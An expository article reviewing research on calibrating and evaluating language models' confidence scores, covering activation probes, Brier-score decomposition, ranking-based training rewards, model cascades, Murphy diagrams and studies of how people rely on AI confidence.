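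Even when grouping questions helps, it leaves many mistakes unidentified. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits a separate temperature to each type of question for a model called Laya. Laya's average confidence was 22 percentage points too high on questions with eleven or more options and 5 points too low on questions with three to five. On the questions with eleven or more options, 184 answers had a raw confidence of at least 0.99, but only 82.1% of them were correct. The correction lowered their average confidence to 0.830, close to their actual accuracy, but the 33 wrong answers were still mixed in with the 151 correct ones.

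### A fair comparison between two scores

To find out whether a new score discriminates better or is only better calibrated, a researcher can recalibrate the old and new scores on the same labelled cases and then compare them. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for this test. Its scores predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question, not whether the model's own answer is correct, but the method applies equally well to both.

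The scores come from a readout, also called a probe, which is a small classifier fitted to a language model's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained one version on unanswerable questions with their passages, and the other on the same questions with the passage field left blank. The labels and answerable examples were identical. They then fitted a separate Platt formula to each readout, using the same labelled examples, and tested both versions on 1,312 questions from 164 new articles in the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. They used the CORP method to split the Brier scores into components. Half of the test questions were answerable, so the uncertainty component was 0.250.

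| Model and training | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, passages kept | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.167 | 0.947 |
| Qwen, passages deleted | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.152 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, passages kept | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.934 |
| Gemma, passages deleted | 0.121 | 0.007 | 0.136 | 0.904 |

Keeping the passages improved discrimination by 0.015 and 0.020 but reduced miscalibration by only 0.002, so adjusting the weaker readouts' scores could not have closed the gap. The weaker readouts were trained on too easy a task. In earlier tests on the fitting articles, readouts of this kind separated answerable questions from blank passages with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Against real passages that lacked the answer, their AUROC ranged from 0.534 to 0.924, depending on the model and layer.

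Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the readout added anything to a simpler score, the probability the model gives to a fixed reply saying that the passage has no answer. Compared with using the simpler score alone, combining it with the better readout lowered the Brier score from 0.097 to 0.085 for Qwen and from 0.119 to 0.095 for Gemma.

The advantage of keeping the passages disappeared for Qwen's final layer and reversed for Gemma with a different kind of classifier. On a second dataset, RepLiQA, AUROC values were above 0.99, but a classifier given the question without the document reached 0.982. High discrimination on RepLiQA is therefore weak evidence that the readout relates the question to the document.

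Better discrimination also did not reduce every kind of error. In a separate test, the researchers used the readouts to decide which of Qwen's answers to withdraw. The better readout let through 502 more exactly correct answers than the weaker one, but also 102 more answers to unanswerable questions. If an unsupported answer does about five times as much harm as losing a correct one, the two readouts perform roughly equally well. Part of this trade-off comes from the thresholds, which the researchers chose to maximise a score that counts both kinds of error.

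### What activations add

Readouts can also predict directly whether an answer is correct. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* fits one on 10,000 trivia questions, using the activations just before a reasoning model gives its final answer. For Qwen3-14B, the readout's ECE on similar questions was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

The readout also discriminated better than stated confidence for Ministral-3-8B, which answered 66.4% of the trivia questions correctly. Always giving the base rate would yield a Brier score of about 0.223. Stated confidence scored 0.263, a skill of −18%, and the readout scored 0.105, a skill of 53%. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.669. A calibrated score's skill cannot exceed twice its AUROC minus one, so a calibrated score with that AUROC could have a skill of at most 34%, which is below the readout's 53%.

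In another case, a readout improved calibration but not discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) covers a model trained to forecast events in the news. The model was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 0.5, and its forecasts at 0.93 proved correct only 70% of the time. A readout lowered ECE from 0.093 to 0.044, but its AUROC was 0.756, compared with 0.758 for stated confidence. Platt scaling of the stated numbers might have done as well on those questions. The readout may still be more robust, because its ECE on questions from Sky Sports was 0.064, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence.

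Stated confidence is a weak baseline, so a harder test is whether activations improve on everything a developer could learn from the text and token probabilities. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tests this on a Qwen and a Llama model. Adding activations raised AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base. Activations alone did better on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions, but the text and token probabilities already gave nearly perfect discrimination there, which left little room for improvement.

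*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) finds a similar overlap for readouts used to locate the point where a chain of reasoning goes wrong. The readouts had an AUROC of about 0.81, but a classifier that used only the text reached about 0.775, so most of their ability to discriminate was available without access to the model's internals. The readouts were well calibrated from the start, with an ECE between 0.014 and 0.024 for the main versions, and scaling lowered it to about 0.01.

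Some of a readout's AUROC may also reflect the difficulty of the questions. If a model is nearly always right on easy questions and wrong on hard ones, a readout that recognises hard questions will get a high AUROC across the whole set, but it won't necessarily help a user choose between two answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also calculates AUROC within each question, comparing right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. This is the same precaution as computing climatology separately for each rain gauge.

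Measuring discrimination across questions can lead to a different conclusion than measuring it between answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses activations from early in the reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be correct. Once the baseline includes question difficulty, the activations add little across questions, but they still help tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

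### Repeated sampling after recalibration

Sampling several answers also provides new information, since the extra answers show which other answers the model is also likely to give. In the studies of activation oracles and causal graphs, agreement among the answers had a much higher AUROC than stated confidence. Data from Chen and colleagues show how much of such an advantage can remain after recalibration. Their agreement score uses a second model to check whether each extra answer contradicts the first.

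On birth dates, Mistral-7B's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.751, while agreement among its sampled answers had a score of 0.057. After isotonic regression, the scores were 0.056 and 0.051. Almost all of the original difference came from miscalibration, which a formula fitted on past cases could remove without extra sampling.

On composers, stated confidence still scored much worse than agreement after recalibration (0.171 versus 0.101). For Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B, agreement was still better in five of the six comparisons. The exception was LLaMA-7B on composers, where stated confidence scored 0.150 and agreement 0.170. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods use different prompts and may be scoring different answers.

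### Training a model to rank its answers

Further training can change the stated confidence itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model checks them, and the training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The usual reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of confidence. Damani and colleagues proposed subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence:

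reward = y − (s − y)²

This adds the Brier score to training. In principle, the score rewards discrimination as well as calibration, because a model gets a smaller penalty if it assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the order of the answers instead. The method pools many answers and sorts them from least to most confident. A correct answer adds a weight that rises with its position, and an incorrect answer subtracts the same weight. With four answers, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so the penalty for a mistake is about eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident. The confidence scores affect the reward only through their order, so the model has no incentive to state accurate percentages.

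They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the average error rate over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better.

| Training reward | AURC | ECE | Accuracy on most confident 10% | AURC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
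| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| Order of answers | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 |

The Brier reward produced by far the best calibration, but the ranking reward was better for finding mistakes. AURC depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Accuracy was similar for the three trained models, so most of the difference in their AURC should come from the ranking. Luo and colleagues checked this on questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. The Brier-trained model had mostly learned to keep its confidence near a base rate, averaging 0.45 on right answers and 0.39 on wrong ones. The model trained with the ranking reward averaged 0.89 on right answers and 0.52 on wrong ones.

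On other tasks, both older rewards left the model with a slightly worse AURC than before training. With the ranking reward, reducing the number of questions in each batch from 48 to 32 worsened AURC on other tasks from 0.41 to 0.47, mainly because of the mathematics questions. The ranking reward's lead over the Brier reward on HotPotQA also narrowed from 0.07 to 0.03 when the models answered with some randomness.

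For comparison, Luo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the model trained only for correctness, using medical exam questions. The fitted temperature of 47.9 compressed the model's stated confidences from a range of 0.5 to 1 to a range of 0.50 to 0.62. The order of the answers stayed the same, and the most confident ones were still 66.6% accurate. No confidence threshold could reach the target of 75%.

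With the ranking reward, the model answered 3.0% of the 1,273 test questions and got 78.9% of those right, or about 30 of 38. With the Brier reward, it answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right, or about 13 of 18, which is just below the target. These samples are too small to show that one model meets the target and the other does not.

Luo and colleagues came close to the older rewards' results without reinforcement learning. They trained the same model on correct answers and used agreement among eight samples as the confidence score. This gave an AURC of 0.51, the same as with the Brier reward, but the model had to answer every question eight times.

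*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that common calibration methods often reduce the separation between an image classifier's confidence in right and wrong predictions. It proposes training for separation, calibration and accuracy together. On one set of photographs, this training scored 95.7 for separation, compared with 93.7 for an earlier training method that ranks predictions by correctness. Accuracy was also higher, at 58.8% compared with 46.3%, so the better separation may partly reflect a better classifier.

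### Steering and fine-tuning on ambiguity

A model may be confidently wrong because its answer doesn't account for a second meaning of the question. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) describes an attempt to use ambiguity to improve confidence estimates. Ambiguous sentences were paired with clear rewrites, such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". The average difference between the model's activations for the two versions gives a direction associated with ambiguity.

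Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model answers. The researchers' other method, DART, fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions with known answers and penalises changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions. The penalty is strongest on questions where the model already gives the correct answer a high probability.

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on open-ended questions, many of them ambiguous. Smooth ECE is a version of ECE without fixed bins. AUC-EURO measures how useful the scores are for deciding when to trust an answer, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination. Higher values are better. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers.

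| Method | Smooth ECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The ambiguity directions improved calibration further, but AUC-EURO was almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning or random directions. The answers were also slightly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Steering helped much less and made the answers worse than the original model's.

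Nikas and colleagues also recalibrated the original and modified models with the same methods, allowing a comparison like the one for the answerability readouts. With confidence based on token probabilities, the AUC-EURO gains from both kinds of fine-tuning generally remained after recalibration across the seven models tested, while the gain from steering remained in only one. Some of the fine-tuning gains may come from more accurate answers rather than better discrimination.

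## What a calibrated score with weak discrimination is good for

Recalibrating confidence scores can help people who use them to make decisions, even though it doesn't separate the wrong answers from the right ones. A calibrated score can show that a group of answers is too unreliable to use.

### When to accept an answer

Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs 4, and passing the question to a person gains and costs nothing. If an answer has probability q of being correct, accepting it gains on average

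q − 4(1 − q) = 5q − 4

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and not answering scores 0, then an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − 4(1 − q). This is positive only if q is above 0.80. If a wrong answer loses c points, the threshold is c ÷ (1 + c). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to test scoring. Deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake encourages a model to answer only when its confidence is above t.

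In the original example, a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, with a score of 0.95 on 800 answers and 0.60 on the other 200. The user gains one point for accepting a right answer and loses four for accepting a wrong one. A user who trusts the raw scores accepts the 800 answers at 0.95, of which 608 are right and 192 are wrong, and loses 160 points overall. Recalibration lowers the scores to 0.76 and 0.46, so the user accepts nothing and loses nothing. To gain points, the user would need scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones. With perfect separation, the user could accept all 700 correct answers and gain 700 points.

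The table shows the total points for other costs.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Raw scores | Recalibrated scores | 0.70 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 400 | 416 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 224 | 224 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −160 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −1,120 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty for a mistake is 2 points, recalibration changes no decisions, and even a weakly discriminating score gains 124 points more than a constant score. With a penalty of 4 points or more, recalibration prevents a loss, but a constant score would prevent it too.

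Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues proved in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) that comparing the recalibrated score with the cost threshold gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. Moving the threshold on the raw scores works equally well if higher scores never mean a lower chance of being correct, but finding the right threshold requires the same labelled cases as recalibration.

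Their analysis also shows that miscalibration does harm only when it puts a score on the wrong side of the threshold. The average loss per answer is then (1 + c) times the distance between the threshold and the share of answers that are actually correct. In the example this is 5 × (0.80 − 0.76) = 0.20 points, or 160 points for 800 answers. The loss is the same whether the raw score was 0.95 or 0.85, because both are above the threshold.

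ECE, which counts every gap between confidence and accuracy, is therefore a poor guide to how much recalibration will improve decisions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues confirmed this with six language models and 14 hate-speech datasets. ECE was very weakly correlated with the benefit of recalibration, while an estimate based on their formula explained 88% of the variation in the benefit from isotonic regression. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Fine-tuning did better but required much more computation.

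A developer might instead tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this with penalties from 0.1 to 100 and found that models hardly changed how often they abstained. At high penalties, they lost far more than they would have if the researchers had used a threshold on the models' stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Training may eventually fix this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model to follow any threshold given in the prompt, but notes that an earlier attempt left hallucination rates largely unchanged across thresholds.

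### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram plots the average loss at every possible threshold. At a threshold θ, each wrong answer accepted adds a penalty of 2θ, and each right answer rejected adds 2(1 − θ). At θ = 0.80 the penalties are 1.6 and 0.4, the same 4-to-1 ratio as in the example.

Lower curves are better. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that the area under the curve equals the Brier score, and that its height at θ = 0.5 is the error rate of someone who predicts "correct" whenever the score is above 0.5. A forecast whose curve is lower than another's everywhere is the better choice for every user, however they weigh accepting a wrong answer against rejecting a right one.

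In the example, the recalibrated scores do better than a constant 0.70 only at thresholds between 0.46 and 0.76. Below 0.46 the user accepts every answer, and above 0.76 the user accepts none. The scores therefore affect which answers the user accepts only if a mistake does between about 0.85 and 3.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

A narrower band of scores is useful to even fewer people. After Platt scaling, all of Llama 3.2-3B's scores were between 0.56 and 0.61. A user relying on these scores would accept some answers and reject others only if the harm from a wrong answer was between about 1.3 and 1.6 times the benefit of a correct one. At any other ratio, the user would accept all the answers or none of them.

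Murphy diagrams can also show differences that an overall score hides. The Korean solar flare forecast has a better Brier score than the Dublin one, but the Dublin forecast is better for users with thresholds up to about 0.30, such as those for whom a missed flare is much worse than a false alarm.

Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, found a similar pattern in thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical seas north of Australia. Automated forecasts did no better than always forecasting the best constant probability. Meteorologists' manual corrections mainly improved calibration, and brought the forecasts roughly level with the constant. A newer automated system improved both calibration and discrimination, and beat the constant at every lead time from one to seven days.

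The meteorologists' corrections often capped the chance of a thunderstorm just below 30% to match a separate outlook that called storms "possible" rather than "likely". This made the one-day forecasts better for users who act at thresholds of 30% or slightly higher, but worse for those with thresholds between 22% and 29%.

### Thresholds and error counts

Calibrated scores let a developer calculate a threshold from the costs and recalculate it when they change, whereas with raw scores the developer has to search for one. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) points out that no formula converts a target error rate into a threshold on raw confidence, and Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, writes that developers often adjust thresholds by hand for each new use. Calibration does not remove all of this work, because a recalibration formula fitted on one kind of question may fail on another.

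A legal study shows how much a threshold can matter when discrimination stays the same. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested several ways of predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, all with an AUROC of roughly 0.8. Recalibration, stricter acceptance rules and the removal of one faulty component raised accuracy on automatically decided cases from 85.9% to 96.8%, but the published error rates imply that the share of cases decided automatically fell from about 27% to 16%. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, did not separate the effect of recalibration from that of the other changes.

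Calibrated scores can also be used to estimate the number of mistakes in a batch, by adding up 1 − score over all the answers. In the example, this sum is 120 for the raw scores and 300, the true number of mistakes, for the recalibrated ones. A manager could use the estimate to decide how many reviewers to hire, or whether to use the batch at all.

A constant 0.70 would also predict 300 mistakes, so predicting the total does not require discrimination as long as the mix of questions stays the same. If the mix changes, even weak discrimination can help. Suppose the next 1,000 answers include 500 from the low-scoring group instead of 200. If the share correct in each group has not changed, the recalibrated scores predict 390 mistakes, while the constant still predicts 300.

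### Passing questions between models

In a model cascade, a small model answers first, and a larger model takes over if the small one's answer looks unreliable. Calibration makes confidence scores comparable between models. Suppose two models answer the same questions. One gives all its answers a score of 0.95 and is right 76% of the time, while the other gives all its answers 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. Choosing the answer with the higher raw score gives 76% accuracy, and choosing by recalibrated score gives 85%.

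In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a cascade on this idea. They recalibrated a small and a large model on labelled questions, then grouped the questions by the small model's confidence. For each group, they measured how much more confident the large model was on average. The cascade passes a new question to the large model only if the question falls into a group where that difference is large.

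The researchers tested the cascade with LLaMA-8B and LLaMA-70B on five benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, science and general knowledge. For any given share of questions left to the small model, recalibrated scores gave higher accuracy than raw ones. On MMLU, a cascade of two large models, Qwen-32B and LLaMA-70B, was more accurate than either model alone. The choice between temperature scaling, Platt scaling and histogram binning made little difference. With image classifiers, recalibration hardly helped, because the small model was already well calibrated.

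Kotte used a cascade of models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to interpret 75,000 photo-search queries. Isotonic regression lowered the small model's ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. The reported cost was 31% lower than using the large model for everything, and F1 was 0.91 instead of 0.93. But the reported cost leaves out running the small model on the queries it passes to the large one, even though it has to process every query to produce a confidence score. The published costs imply that it passed on about 53% of the queries, so the full saving is about 13%.

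The cascade was also about 5% cheaper than a rival method that reached the same F1 with a threshold on the same raw signal. That difference is hard to attribute to calibration, because isotonic regression keeps the queries in the same order apart from ties. Within a single model, calibration makes the threshold easier to find.

### Effects on human users

People do not necessarily follow the threshold rule when they see a confidence score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of questions right on their own. The researchers told them the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their accuracy rose only to 49.8% after they saw its answers. Copying every answer would probably have worked much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations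 that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

With enough feedback, people can do some of the recalibration themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's confidence score whether its answer was right, and told them the result each time. The table compares their accuracy in the first ten and last ten of 50 rounds.

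| AI's confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with scores that were too high or too low as with the standard ones. When the scores were reversed, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. These scores discriminated so well that someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Practice cannot make up for poor discrimination in the same way, and people outside a laboratory often don't find out whether an answer was right.

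Deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found across four tasks that people made better final judgments when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been, probably because they otherwise gave good advice too little weight.

Understated confidence may be better for teaching. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preregistered experiment published in November 2026, 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate and then worked without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only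 the predicted cell type.

Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with their average miscalibration falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Judging by the published averages, their estimates were about 2% worse than always saying 50% before they practised with the AI, and about 11% better afterwards. Most of that gain came from calibration. Their discrimination did not clearly improve more than the other groups' did, so they had probably learned to be less certain in general rather than to recognise which cells were hard to classify.

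The cautious display suited novices who classified only about 70% of the cells correctly on their own. It might not suit experts. The researchers tested people immediately after practice, so they don't know whether the improvement lasts. They recommend keeping the accurate probabilities available and telling people when a display has been altered for teaching.

### What an evaluation should publish

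Model developers rarely publish calibration results for confidence scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. Calculating one requires only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each answer.

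That would be an improvement, but not enough. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in practice and suggest that a calibrated model's mistakes are "flagged". But their example of a calibrated model gives every answer a score of 0.7, so its scores can't distinguish mistakes from correct answers. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) report AUROC alongside ECE to guard against this problem.

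An evaluation should report ECE, AUROC and skill over the base rate. In the 1,000-answer example, only skill has a different value for each of the raw scores, the recalibrated scores and the constant 0.70. But low skill could come from poor calibration or poor discrimination, and ECE and AUROC help to show which.

Readers also need the base rate and the source of the labelled questions used for recalibration. If possible, the evaluation should repeat all three measures on a different kind of question without refitting the formula, since many people will use the scores that way.
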